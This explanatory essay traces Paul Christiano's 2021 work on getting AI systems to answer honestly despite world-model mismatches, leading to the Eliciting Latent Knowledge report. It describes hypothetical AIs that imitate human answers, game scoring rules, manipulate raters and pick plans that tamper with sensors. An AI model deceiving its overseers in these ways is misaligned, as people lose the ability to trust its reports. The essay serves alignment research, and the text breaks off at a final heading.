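# Paul Christiano's "Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches" (2021) and the path to Eliciting Latent Knowledge

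## The problem Christiano was working on in early 2021

"Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches" is a blog post on AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at the AI company OpenAI, published it on 13 June 2021. An AI that predicts events well needs a world-model, an internal account of what states the world can be in, how likely each is, and what each would look like to an observer. This account may not use the concepts people use. An AI that learns to answer questions might therefore translate what it knows into human terms, or it might give the answer a person would have given after seeing the same evidence. Both ways of answering can fit the training answers, and Christiano argued that imitating the person may be easier to learn. Six months later, Christiano, Cotra and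 Xu (2021) published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a longer research report centered on the same case.

The post assumes readers are familiar with about three years of earlier proposals, most of them Christiano's own, and with why he had come to doubt them.

### Supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisors

Anyone who trains an AI needs a way to score what it does. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can check the label on a photograph. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, where no single person can do the job or judge the result in reasonable time. The usual fallback is to score something measurable instead, such as users' reported satisfaction, but an AI that trains hard enough on that score may learn to manipulate users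 into giving high ratings.

Their proposal, iterated amplification, lets the AI help the person who trains it. The person splits a hard question into subquestions, passes these to several copies of the current AI, and combines the replies into an answer. The AI then trains to predict the answer given by this team of person and copies. As long as the team does somewhat better than one copy alone, the AI always has slightly better answers to imitate, and the cycle can repeat. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an enormous team of copies of that person would have said.

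The experiments used five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Models trained this way learned almost as quickly as models that received the correct answers. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of solved questions. But a hand-written program played the part of the human throughout, so the results are not evidence about whether people can split up real questions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged.

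There are also questions that even a skilled team cannot answer by breaking them into subquestions. In an interview with Daniel Filan released in December 2021, Christiano gave the example of the height of the Eiffel Tower, which somebody has to go and look at to find out. A neural network absorbs many such facts from its training data, along with intuitions that nobody has put into words. The finished AI may know the height without knowing how to find it out, so its copies cannot walk a human through how it was learned.

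*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano 2020) had already named this worry. It informally defines a fact as accessible if people can check it for themselves, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right also gets this one right. All other facts are inaccessible. For example, a model that predicts what Alice will say next can be tested against her actual words. It may do well because it represents her thoughts in detail, but no one can check a report of those thoughts, and a model that only predicts speech has no mechanism for producing one. The same gap exists between a bank statement and the money someone really has, and between what a screen shows and whether an intruder controls the computer.

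Suppose the trainers ask about Alice's thoughts anyway and reward whatever sounds plausible and consistent. A model could learn new machinery for describing what it represents, or it could predict which answer will please the person doing the training. The second strategy relies on predicting observable human behaviour, which the model already does well. Once the model understands its own training process, this strategy should score at least as well as honesty, and it may take much less to specify. Christiano noticed a possible weakness, which is that the strategy looks wasteful because the model first works out what is true and then works out what to say. He could not see how to exploit this, because a general preference for models that use less computation over simpler ones might leave the resulting AI unable to compete with others.

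Competition was also why he treated the problem as a danger and not merely a lost opportunity. He asked readers to imagine a company run entirely on tests of easily measured quantities. Its code would become unmaintainable and it would use up its customers' goodwill. People who could see only accessible facts would be in a similar position when competing with AI systems that used everything they knew to pursue a measurable long-term goal. In 2020 he still thought iterated amplification was the best concrete strategy to scale up, but he doubted that it could be enough alone. He and his co-authors turned that doubt into a counterexample in the December 2021 report.

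About a month after naming the problem he had a candidate remedy, imitative generalization. The idea is to search for the information that would best help people make predictions, and then let people answer using it. Beth Barnes worked on it with him at OpenAI, and Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explained it with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, while some huskies in the new photographs stand on grass. A network may learn that white pixels in the lower half mean "husky", which fits the labelled set perfectly. So the search runs over written instructions instead. If Z is a set of instructions, x a photograph and y its label, the search looks for the Z that maximises

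log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the instructions on their face, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability they give to a label when they take the instructions on trust. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" predicts the labels as well as the rule about white pixels does, and people find it far more believable. People then label the new photographs with the winning instructions in hand, and a model learns to imitate them.

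The hard part is choosing a form for Z. People can read text, but it would have to be impossibly long to hold what a large network knows about images, let alone protein folding. A neural network with written notes on its parts could hold more, provided the notes are true. Someone could label a snow detector "husky detector" without reducing accuracy on the training photographs, so the method would depend on people noticing that the network's structure makes the label implausible.

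### ARC and the search for hard cases

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. On 27 April, he announced in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) that he was working full-time on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a new non-profit of which he was at first the only member. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread that opened three days later, he said he had made the move mainly because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work. He told Filan that he had spent years mostly writing code and now stared at whiteboards.

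Christiano would write down a training method that might produce a trustworthy AI, then try to tell a plausible story in which it produced one that deliberately deceived people. If the story was coherent, he counted the method as a failure, even if the story was unlikely. He would then reduce the story to its simplest form, look for a method that handled just that case, and start again.

Christiano examined imitative generalization this way in March 2021. Suppose an AI models the world as atoms and finds an easy way to read the camera data off the simulated atoms. A manual containing only that much already predicts the data. Adding a page explaining which atoms make up a person makes the manual longer, and so less probable, without improving its predictions. The search therefore discards that page, even though people need it. Christiano then found a flaw in his story, because no computer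 can simulate, atom by atom, a world that contains the computer. But the same problem arises with any model whose concepts are lower-level than ours, or simply strange to us.

Critics of this style of work object that no real network would learn anything so tidy. Christiano answered that he knew of no alignment technique that works *because* an AI's thinking is messy, so a technique that fails on a clean example is unlikely to work on a complicated one. That is a reasonable bet, but a failure story shows only that a method lacks a guarantee, not how often it would fail in practice. He put the chance of finding a strategy that survives all such stories at 25 to 50 percent, and said most people around him thought it was lower.

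### The naive training strategy

By early summer, the method he was testing in this way was about the simplest one available. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (10 June 2021) calls it the "naive training strategy". The strategy is to train an AI to do some job, such as making money, and at the same time to answer a wide range of questions about the world. The question-answering part of the training uses only questions that people can answer reliably, in the hope that the AI will answer the rest honestly too. Christiano wanted any knowledge the AI uses to do the job well to also show up in its answers, though he was not asking it to explain its decisions. For example, if the AI bought a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger when someone asks.

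The hope rests on there being some simple way to translate the AI's world-model into ordinary language. Christiano called the policy of reporting what the AI knows in this way the intended policy. The instrumental policy instead answers in whatever way scores well in training, for example by predicting what a human would say. The two can give the same answers to the training questions, but they give different answers when people are wrong. In an example from May 2021, an AI watches several days of video and forecasts what will happen to Alice. If its world-model correctly predicts that somebody will blackmail her and hide the fact, an AI with the intended policy mentions the blackmail, while one with the instrumental policy answers as a person who had noticed nothing would. Changing the scoring rule does not remove the difficulty, because a policy can still answer in whatever way scores well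 under the new rule.

Christiano had avoided this crude strategy for years because he feared the instrumental policy. But in his experience, a large share of the machine-learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected something like it to work once models became smart enough, while many alignment researchers thought the whole project was hopeless. He wanted to find the simplest hard case before siding with either group.

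In a post of 28 May 2021, Christiano had described two ways to end up with the instrumental policy. One is labelling errors. For example, somebody might count the chairs in a room and miss one that is hidden from view. An AI that knows about the hidden chair then scores better by predicting the miscount than by reporting the true number. In a large enough dataset, even a few errors that the AI can predict will make training favour the instrumental policy.

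The other is reuse, which would remain even if the labels were flawless. A good enough world-model already contains people and can predict what they will say, so the instrumental policy only has to use that part of the model. The intended policy needs rules connecting the world-model to the meanings of words, and those meanings contain a lot of detail that can't be compressed.

### The bit count

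Christiano used a simplicity prior to see how much reuse matters. This prior assumes that, among models that fit the data, training favours those that take fewer bits to specify. Each additional bit halves a model's prior probability. He divided the AI into a world-model and a "head", the last part of the network, which turns the world-model's contents into an answer. As an illustration, the world-model might take N bits, say a trillion, while an honest head takes 10,000 and a human-predicting head takes 1,000. Nobody had measured these quantities.

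Both policies need the same world-model, so only their heads affect the comparison. The instrumental policy takes N + 1,000 bits to specify, and the intended policy takes N + 10,000. The 9,000-bit difference is tiny compared with a trillion bits, but it makes the instrumental policy 2^9,000 times more probable.

Christiano thought the problem was that the intended policy has to specify what words mean twice, once directly and once inside the world-model, as part of specifying a population of humans who also know what words mean. His algorithm tries to remove this duplication by changing the order in which training fills in the model.

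In the first stage, training specifies both heads and half of the world-model, leaving out the facts about how humans answer questions. This takes N/2 + 10,000 + 1,000 = N/2 + 11,000 bits. In the second stage, training fills in the other half of the world-model, subject to the requirement that the two heads give the same answers on the training questions.

The condition is where the saving comes from. Without it, picking out one completion of the world-model would cost N/2 bits. Most completions, though, contain "humans" who use words wrongly, so that the human-predicting head disagrees with the honest one. How many pass? The honest head costs 10,000 bits, so a random draw from the simplicity prior hits on correct usage with probability 2^−10,000. Christiano assumed that randomly drawn humans would do neither better nor worse. Then one completion in 2^10,000 survives, and picking the right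 one from among the survivors costs only N/2 − 10,000 bits. The total is

(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

| What training specifies | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| World-model and human-predicting head | N + 1,000 |
| World-model and honest head | N + 10,000 |
| Both heads and half the world-model, then the rest on condition that the heads agree | N + 1,000 |

A reader objected that the saving should be 9,000 bits, the difference between the heads, which would leave the total at N + 2,000. Christiano answered that the size of the human-predicting head does not affect the saving. That head only looks up what the humans in the world-model say, and the saving depends on how rarely randomly drawn humans would say the right thing.

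So this step removes the handicap on honesty, at least in theory, but Christiano did not think it could give honesty an advantage. Training can always make the two heads agree by turning one into a copy of the other, so requiring agreement can at most offset the complexity added by the honest head. The resulting model has two heads that match on every training question, and their complexity gives no reason to trust one over the other afterwards. Christiano planned to break the tie in a second step, where a more careful labelling process, with help from AI systems, would catch some of the mistakes in the simple human labels. Those corrected examples would count against a head that merely predicts the simple labels. A third step would add an answer to the training data only when people were confident that it was better than an alternative.

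Even the tie requires that the training questions be varied enough to rule out nearly all wrong uses of language, that the human answers to them be correct, and that randomly drawn humans be no better at language than the simplicity prior. If a random world-model ran physics forward from the big bang until speakers evolved, correct usage might be fairly common among the completions, and the agreement condition would save fewer bits. Christiano thought such cases would be harmless in combination with iterated amplification, but did not work them out.

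The algorithm, taken literally, also requires a lot of computation, because it has to search the possible second stages again for every first stage it considers. Christiano was fairly optimistic about finding a shortcut, since the best second stage should change only slowly as the first stage changes. He was much less comfortable with another detail. A network could reach agreement by making its world so simple that every question has an easy answer. To prevent this, he proposed holding the honest head fixed while measuring disagreement, which made the behaviour of the whole algorithm harder to reason about.

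Christiano expected little of the specific design to last, and by 10 June he thought it had not succeeded, though he was still hopeful that some approach could deal with both labelling errors and reuse. He had also changed his mind about imitative generalization, and now thought the manual that people consult would sometimes need a neural network to translate between the AI's concepts and human language. A network trained to translate can instead learn to predict what people would say.

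## The June 2021 argument: two ways an AI could answer

Three days after *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano published a case that is harder for the naive strategy to handle. In the May version of the problem, an AI imitates people because its world-model already contains a model of them that it can reuse. The June post drops this assumption. Even if an AI has no other reason to model people, imitating them might be simpler than answering honestly, because its concepts differ from theirs and the translation between the two may take many bits to specify.

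### Two world-models

Christiano writes a world-model as a list of four things. The human's model is W = (S, P, Ω, O), and the AI's is W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′).

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Possible histories of the world | S, for example rigid objects moving around | S′, for example small parts that join and separate |
| How likely each history is | P | P′ |
| Possible observations, such as videos | Ω | Ω |
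| What an observer would see in each history | O | O′ |

P covers both how things start out (cars are probably on the road, fish are probably in the ocean) and how they change (most histories roughly obey Newton's laws). The AI and the human share Ω because they watch the same cameras.

Ordinary language fits the human's model. A function called Answer takes a question q and a probability distribution over S, and returns a reply such as "there was a cat, but it probably left just now". An ideal human who sees the observations ω works out which histories could have produced them, weights those histories by P, and replies:

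HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

Real people get tired and make mistakes. Christiano hoped that techniques like those he had proposed in May would get an AI to learn something close to this ideal instead of copying their mistakes. So the failure he describes does not depend on careless labelling.

An honest AI also needs a correspondence c, which turns a history in S′ into a history in S. For example, c might group small parts into objects, or sort plants into trees and everything else. The AI draws its conclusions in its own model, translates them with c, and then puts them into words:

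IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

HumanAnswer amounts to a different translation, which goes through the observations. It takes a history s′ from the AI's model, works out what the camera would show, and asks what a human would conclude from that footage:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

The result is a probability distribution over human histories, and facts about s′ that do not show up on camera have no effect on it. In the later ELK report, the direct translator corresponds to IntendedAnswer and the human simulator to HumanAnswer.

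Christiano did not think people reason this way. He chose the model because it is simple enough to analyse and because he expected the same difficulty to arise in more realistic models.

### A cat on video

Suppose a video shows a cat in a room. Before watching it, the human gives a probability of 0.5 to a real cat, 0.499 to no cat, and 0.001 to an empty room with a faked picture of a cat on the screen. (The numbers are illustrative.) The video rules out the second case, so the chance of a real cat becomes 0.5 / 0.501, and HumanAnswer is about 99.8% "cat".

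The video also contains a faint flicker. The human treats it as noise, equally likely whether the cat is real or fake, so it doesn't change their odds. The AI recognises it as a sign of tampering and puts 95% on a fake, so IntendedAnswer gives "cat" a probability of 5%. If the AI had started from the human's odds of 500 to 1 against a fake, the flicker would have to be 9,500 times as likely with tampering as without it to reach 95%.

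The route through c* discards this knowledge. A real cat and a fake one both lead to the same video, so c* gives "99.8% cat" for either, however sure the AI is that the picture is a fake.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which came out of a week working with Christiano on this problem, explains how training could produce such an AI. People label the training videos with hindsight, so their answers are better than anyone could give from the videos alone. To match them, the AI has to learn a detailed simulation of the room. But "cat" is a concept in the human's model, not in the simulation, so the AI still has to find the cat. The simplest way may be to simulate a camera too and interpret its video as a human would. This gives wrong answers when the simulation includes somebody hacking the camera.

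### Problem 1: things people have no concept for

Christiano describes two problems. Problem 1 is that even IntendedAnswer might not be good enough, because c discards anything the human's model can't represent. If the AI models bacteria and the human does not, c keeps the fact that Alice is sick but drops the bacteria, and her illness seems unpredictable to the human.

In his more worrying example, an AI's plan includes building tiny machines that people have never imagined. Translated into human terms, the early part of the plan shows people in control, when computers made of these machines are actually steering the future. People who ask whether they are safe and free to think things through could get a completely wrong answer.

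Christiano had expected this to be a severe problem, but by June he thought it was probably tolerable. He gave several reasons:

- People do not need to understand everything now. They can ask the AI to keep them safe, protect their ability to deliberate, and keep their options open. If their deliberation goes well, they will eventually learn about the tiny machines and can judge them then.
- To corrupt that deliberation, the machines must have effects that people can describe. Suppose they nudge apparently random events in people's brains so that people end up choosing to make more paperclips. An AI that understands the bias can report it without explaining the machines.
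- The harm might take decades to appear, while the AI's predictions cover only a few weeks. But an AI that causes such harm on purpose, or could prevent it, must be reasoning somehow about the long run. People then need an honest version of that reasoning, not a lesson about tiny machines.
- The long-run reasoning might happen inside a computer built from the machines. In that case the AI must either simulate that computer or reason about why it acts as it does, and people could try to translate that knowledge directly.

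Christiano concluded, though not confidently, that events people cannot understand matter only if they have consequences people can understand, at least as long as people can otherwise compete with the AI.

The first reason depends heavily on the second, because waiting to learn more is safe only if nothing has already interfered with people's thinking. The second is easiest to accept when the machines are pushing people toward paperclips, which everyone can recognise. If the machines pushed people toward an outcome that people had no words for, the AI could perhaps tell them that their choices were biased, but not toward what. The last two reasons rely on solving another open problem, getting honest long-run reasoning out of an AI, which Christiano acknowledged might be hard. Together they make a fair case that missing concepts are not a separate source of disaster, but they don't show that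 people would be safe.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* gives an example of how odd even an accurate translation could be. Unknown tiny machines are about to build a sandcastle in someone's bedroom. The AI can warn that a sandcastle will appear out of nowhere, which is all but impossible under the person's model, but it can't explain why using concepts the person has. The person at least learns about the sandcastle. Christiano and colleagues later similarly argued that honest answers to even the narrowest questions may be enough to guide a very capable AI.

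### Problem 2: corrupted observations

Christiano thought Problem 2 was the one that had to be solved. HumanAnswer relies on the observations, and tampering that is obvious in the AI's model may be invisible in the human's. The tiny machines could hack a camera or build a fake village for it to film. The human might then conclude that everything was going well when the AI's model showed a disaster.

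Choosing plans by these answers makes the problem worse. A hacked sensor can show a level of security that no real building could achieve, so an AI that searches hard for plans that look secure will tend to find plans that hack the sensors.

One version of this problem, from the week of work with Christiano, is set in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. The AI models every cell. The human sees only how many cells are on in each block of 10 million by 10 million cells. These counts form a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 blocks, with one frame every 100 million steps. The human uses them to distinguish stable regions ("still life"), churning regions ("soup") and small patterns that travel across the grid ("gliders").

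In this toy world, a glider crossing the grid stands for people deliberating, and thick walls of still life protect it. An adversary then turns part of a wall into a special soup that keeps its cell count steady. Because the counts look like those of still life, HumanAnswer reports an intact wall, while IntendedAnswer reports soup. The human already has the concept of soup, so they can understand the warning.

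Christiano thought the problem was tractable largely because he was asking only for correct answers about familiar things. Discussions of ontology identification, the search for the right correspondence, usually dealt with alien concepts. His examples also leave out whether an AI has goals, what people value, and how reliable a system must be when the stakes are high. They still end in catastrophe, which persuaded him that he had isolated a small part of the alignment problem rather than restated all of it.

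### Why imitation might take fewer bits

The existence of a bad policy does not show that training would find it. For that, Christiano used an argument from simplicity, which runs as follows:

1. Training follows a simplicity prior.
2. HumanAnswer and IntendedAnswer both fit the data, because people can tell what is happening in the training examples.
3. Both need the AI's world-model W′ to predict events, and both need Answer to handle language.
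4. To connect the two, IntendedAnswer needs c, while HumanAnswer needs the human's world-model W.
5. W and W′ describe the same world, so W takes fewer bits to specify once W′ is in place. There is no similar reason to expect c to be cheap.

Christiano first made a cruder version of the argument, in which HumanAnswer needs only the two world-models while IntendedAnswer also needs c. But W′ and c together mostly determine W, so an honest AI would not have to specify both c and W in full. The comparison is therefore between the complexity of c and the complexity of W given W′.

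Suppose, for illustration, that c takes 20,000 bits and W would take 30,000 on its own. If requiring W to make roughly the same predictions as W′ saves 18,000 bits, W takes only 12,000, and imitation needs 8,000 fewer bits than honesty. If the requirement saves only 5,000, W takes 25,000, and honesty needs 5,000 fewer bits than imitation. Christiano gave no such figures. He did not know how to define "roughly the same predictions", or whether such a requirement could save many bits, but he assumed a strong version to be conservative.

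Christiano expects c to lose because people may learn about the world by something like a search for simple models that predict everyday experience well. If so, a simplicity prior restricted to models that predict well is close to the best way of guessing W. Picking a correspondence at random also produces a human-style world-model, but there is no particular reason to expect it to be the one people actually have.

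### Why the May algorithm does not help

*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* proposed an algorithm that aimed to remove this kind of handicap by using the agreement condition to offset the honest head's added complexity.

In the June problem, the good model first specifies c, Answer and everything in W′ except the humans. It then fills in humans whose answers agree with IntendedAnswer on a small set of correctly answered questions. The bad model leaves out c and fills in the humans and W together, requiring that the humans agree with HumanAnswer and that W be consistent with W′. Both models now save bits by requiring agreement, so the saving no longer offsets the bits needed to specify c. This leaves the same comparison between the complexity of c and the complexity of W given W′, and Christiano thought it very plausible that the bad model would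 be simpler.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, another follow-up done with Christiano, found that the May algorithm had trouble even with the problem it was designed for. A bad model can impose other conditions, such as requiring its world-model to be free of contradictions or one part of each input to be predictable from the rest. If such a condition already settles most of how people use language, requiring the heads to agree removes little further complexity, too little to offset what the honest head adds. A repaired version checks agreement on every question that a human ought to understand. Training can get around that check by filling in humans who understand nothing, an attack the follow-up calls "rocks for brains" and considers basically fatal.

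### Doubts about the argument

Christiano described his case as shaky. He was not very confident that IntendedAnswer was more complex, and he thought simple fixes might exist even if it was. He wanted to check the abstract story against specific examples of W, W′ and c. The complexity comparison is the weakest part of the argument because it rests on an analogy about how people learn and on quantities nobody had estimated.

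The follow-up to the May algorithm addressed a closely related question, whether honest translation into language is really more complex than mimicry once the AI has a world-model with people in it. Its answer was "Maybe". Such a world-model should already contain a lot of information about language, which an honest head could reuse. But if the AI represents people as masses of neurons, that information may be hard to extract. If the AI represents how people reason, including their mistakes, the simplest thing to copy may be that flawed reasoning. Christiano and colleagues later judged honesty more likely than mimicry when the AI's model is small, but not when it is very large.

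In a comment under the June post, Christiano pointed out a further gap concerning scoring. Suppose the AI outputs a probability distribution over human histories, and a person scores it after seeing what the cameras show. HumanAnswer spreads its probability over every history that fits the footage, while IntendedAnswer can be more definite because the AI may have information that the footage does not show. The post's conclusion holds if spreading probability out never lowers the score, which is plausible when the person cannot tell which definite answer is right.

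A rule that penalises uncertainty would change this. If a second cat is hidden behind a sofa, HumanAnswer might give a 10% chance that it is there, while IntendedAnswer says it is there. The penalty favours the definite answer, so IntendedAnswer could easily score better. Requiring the answers to satisfy certain independence conditions (for instance, that two events be unrelated once their common cause is known) might also rule out HumanAnswer.

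But neither rule guarantees honesty. Christiano defined a third policy, InstrumentalAnswer, which outputs whichever distribution p has the highest expected score r(p, ω) according to the AI's own predictions of ω. By definition, no other policy has a higher expected score under those predictions. In the hidden cat example, it could give, with certainty, whatever answer the scorer finds convincing. Christiano thought InstrumentalAnswer was about as simple as HumanAnswer, though it might need slightly more computation.

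### Five approaches

Christiano listed five ways forward, none of which he could yet turn into a working algorithm.

The most direct response was to hope that c is simple after all. Training might specify c first and then look for a W consistent with c and W′. If c narrowed down the possible human world-models enough, it would shorten the description of W by at least as much as c itself added. Alternatively, training could specify both world-models first, and the need to make them consistent might leave few candidates for c. Christiano found this second possibility a bit implausible, but he did not yet have the concrete examples needed to decide either way.

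The **continuity** argument compares two situations, one with a real cat and one with a hacked camera. REAL′ and FAKE′ are these situations in the AI's model, and REAL and FAKE are their counterparts in the human's. The correct map c sends REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE, while c* sends both to REAL. If FAKE′ changes slightly, so that the hack leaves a visible glitch, the result under c stays near FAKE, but the result under c* jumps from REAL to somewhere near FAKE because a human can now see that something is wrong.

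To exploit such jumps, Christiano considered changes that people can describe in words, such as "suppose the camera rotated a little to the left". For a change t, let f′ apply it in the AI's model and f in the human's. The constraint is that changing and then translating should give the same result as translating and then changing:

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)).

The obstacle is learning f′. Nobody knows what a camera rotation looks like inside an unfamiliar world-model, and the easy way to find out is to use c*, which brings the problem back. Christiano thought it would be brittle to rely instead on assumptions about s′, such as that flipping a few of its bits makes a small change to the world.

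*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* found another difficulty with a similar constraint, in which the change is the passage of time. A map that sends every situation to an empty grid satisfies the constraint perfectly, since an empty grid stays empty. More generally, training that penalises uncertainty favours maps that send everything to parts of the human's model that are easy to predict. In the post's hypothetical example, the map encodes the whole world in a computer inside the human's model. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* later used the contrast between real and faked scenes without this constraint. It discusses rewarding answers that vary more, since only an honest translator can tell apart two worlds that look identical on camera.

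**Better observations** would make imitation more complex. HumanAnswer fits the training data only if it accounts for all the evidence people used to produce the labels. AI helpers could gather that evidence in increasingly ingenious ways, until modelling the process took more bits than c. But people wouldn't understand how the helpers' sensors worked, so they would have to ask the helpers what the readings meant, which again requires honest answers. The process might also stop getting more complex. If even a very smart helper can only build smaller and smaller cameras, a bad policy needs only a rough upper limit on what people could observe.

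Christiano suspected that a bad policy could always skip the details, for example by predicting the outcome of a contest between the helpers and an attacker. If so, the approach would fully succeed only if sensors were easier to defend than to fool, and otherwise it would give honesty a modest advantage. He also found it strange that people would need to build physical sensors to extract something the AI already knew.

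A fourth possibility was to **represent c differently**, instead of as an opaque neural network. Since c produces histories that people can understand, part of it might be written in a form they could inspect, using something like imitative generalization. Another idea was to use the reason a correspondence should exist, which is that both world-models describe one real world, S*. A translation could then go from S′ up to S* and back down to S, instead of through the camera footage. The shortcut c* uses P, O and O′, so it might also lose its advantage if training had to specify the map before any of them. Christiano called these ideas vaguely plausible.

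The most radical approach was not to implement c. Suppose Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill, and someone asks whether she is sick. IntendedAnswer has to fit her condition into the human's categories. It would seem more natural for the AI to explain that the case is unusual, even if it could not convey its full model of the bacteria. Christiano did not think safety required this, but it felt like the right behaviour, which made him wonder whether c was the right goal. The AI could instead say something about how its concepts relate to ours, though he had no method for training it to do so.

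## From the post to the Eliciting Latent Knowledge report

Christiano did not turn any of the five approaches into a working algorithm in 2021, but by December he had stated the problem more clearly. In the interview Filan released on 2 December, he said that the mismatch between an AI's concepts and people's had been his main subject for the past three to six months.

Part of that work was the Game of Life study, in which soup that regulates its own cell counts passes for a solid wall. The grid is simple enough that someone could write code for every part of the problem, including the training questions. Examples in *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* include whether a patch of soup will grow and whether a glider will be in a certain place 20 frames later. The human has only rough rules, such as that soup sometimes settles into still life and sometimes emits a glider. The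 study leaves out a real-world difficulty, that the AI must also model people and their cameras. This was meant to make the problem easier, but the week still ended without a solution.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, the follow-up to the May algorithm, turns Christiano's search for failure stories into a contest between the defender of a training method and an attacker. Besides "rocks for brains", the attacker can fill the world-model with humans who avoid complicated situations. If nobody ever chooses to live for a million years, training may not determine what such a person would say. The December report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting a model to report what it knows, uses a similar contest between a "builder" and a "breaker".

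### The SmartVault

The report by Christiano and colleagues, which ARC announced on 14 December 2021, replaces the cat with a diamond. The diamond is kept in the SmartVault, a building with so many sensors and actuators that an AI has to operate it. The AI's predictor takes the first part of a video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search then picks the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. It may pick a plan that lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake, because the video would look just as good as if the real diamond were still there.

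To catch this, the designers add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault, people can see everything that matters, and any tampering is obvious.

Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". A direct translator checks the points one by one and sets the human's variable accordingly. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from only the actions and the video. As in the June post,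 the two agree on every training scene.

Most of the June ideas have a counterpart in the new setting:

| June 2021 | December 2021 |
|---|---|
| AI's world-model, W′ | Predictor |
| Correspondence, c | Functions from the predictor's variables to the human's |
| IntendedAnswer | Direct translator |
| HumanAnswer | Human simulator |
| Problem 1, missing concepts | Set aside by asking only for narrow elicitation |
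| Problem 2, corrupted observations | Sensor tampering |

### What people would still not be told

Narrow elicitation requires correct answers only to questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron. People expect no explanation beyond chance, so an AI explaining his answer may say it was chance. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that would have remembered it, the AI must not say that he learned the answer at school.

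Christiano and colleagues thought this might be enough for safety. People could ask mundane questions about possible versions of themselves a day from now, such as whether they had eaten, and use the answers to choose which versions to trust with later decisions. Those versions could then choose their own successors, and so on until someone was wise enough to judge the distant future.

In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, from June, Christiano expected an AI to report that hidden machines were biasing people toward paperclips. The December plan does not rely on the AI to report manipulation. Suppose a brilliant marketer designs a ten-second advertisement that leads someone to devote their life to paperclips five years later. The AI would compare this person with versions of them who saw other advertisements. Almost all of those versions would dislike the paperclip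 future, so the AI could discount the one who wanted it without knowing how the advertisement worked.

But the comparison can go wrong. If most possible mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, a simple majority would favour the mad versions of people over the sane version breathing ordinary air. Christiano and colleagues proposed giving more weight to conditions similar to what people are used to. They were also unsure whether an AI could answer all the "what if" questions the plan needs. Their case that narrow answers are enough therefore depends on a second proposal that was also unfinished.

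### Why the cost of honesty can keep growing

At first, honesty looks simpler than imitation in the SmartVault. A human simulator needs the human's whole model, including how its concepts relate, while a direct translator only has to locate each concept in the predictor. One could even train a separate reporter for a single question, so that the translator would need only a few concepts.

The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. The resources a human simulator needs depend only on the human's model, which stays the same. Translation may need more resources as the predictor's concepts move further from the human's, for example from rigid objects to molecules, then atoms, then fields. Christiano and colleagues saw no obvious upper limit on the resources translation could need, even for one narrow type of question.

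This is a stronger argument than the one in June, because it does not depend on how many bits training saves by requiring the two world-models to agree. Even if specifying the human's model takes the full 30,000 bits from the earlier illustration, training stops favoring honesty once translation takes more than that. But the new argument does not establish how large a predictor must be for that to happen, and it assumes that translation keeps getting harder. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the physics example was unrealistic and could not continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They were more worried about messy mismatches that people would struggle to describe as abstractions.

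An appendix works through the comparison in another version of the Game of Life, in which the human sees cell counts for blocks of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. The human knows seven kinds of object, including a "D" of five cells that moves diagonally and an "E" of 13 cells that moves in a straight line. The human also knows some rules; for example, active regions emit a D on 2% of steps. A direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while a human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave.

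Storing the patterns takes few bits for objects of five or 13 cells. But the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the appendix assumes that the rules of behaviour grow more slowly. For large enough objects, translation could therefore take more bits. It could also take more time, because the translator has to check every cell, whereas the human's observations become coarser as the objects get larger.

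The appendix states these growth rates without proving them. A huge but regular pattern may have a short description, so the number of bits need not grow in proportion to the pattern's size. This objection is weaker against the claim about time if the translator must check each cell. The example shows that honesty can require more bits or time in a fully specified world, but it gives no reason to think the same is true of real networks.

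### From the May case to the June case

Christiano's first worry, in May, was that an AI would reuse the model of people it already had. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" moves this case to an appendix on weight-sharing, in which the reporter reuses parts of the predictor. Christiano and his colleagues reasoned that stopping reuse would not stop a reporter from learning to simulate people by itself, which might still be simpler than answering honestly. A method that prevented this would have to rely on something other than simplicity, and would probably also handle reuse. The June case is also more general, since it applies even when the predictor has no reason to model people.

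Christiano and colleagues doubted that the presence of people inside the predictor could help honesty instead. A human simulator also reveals everything that a direct translator reveals about those people, so the rest of the predictor would still have to make up for the direct translator's higher penalty.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also sets aside labelling errors, the other problem from May. Even if the labels were perfect, the two reporters would fit them equally well. And a training method that favoured honesty with perfect labels should tolerate at least a few mistakes.

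### Where amplification falls short

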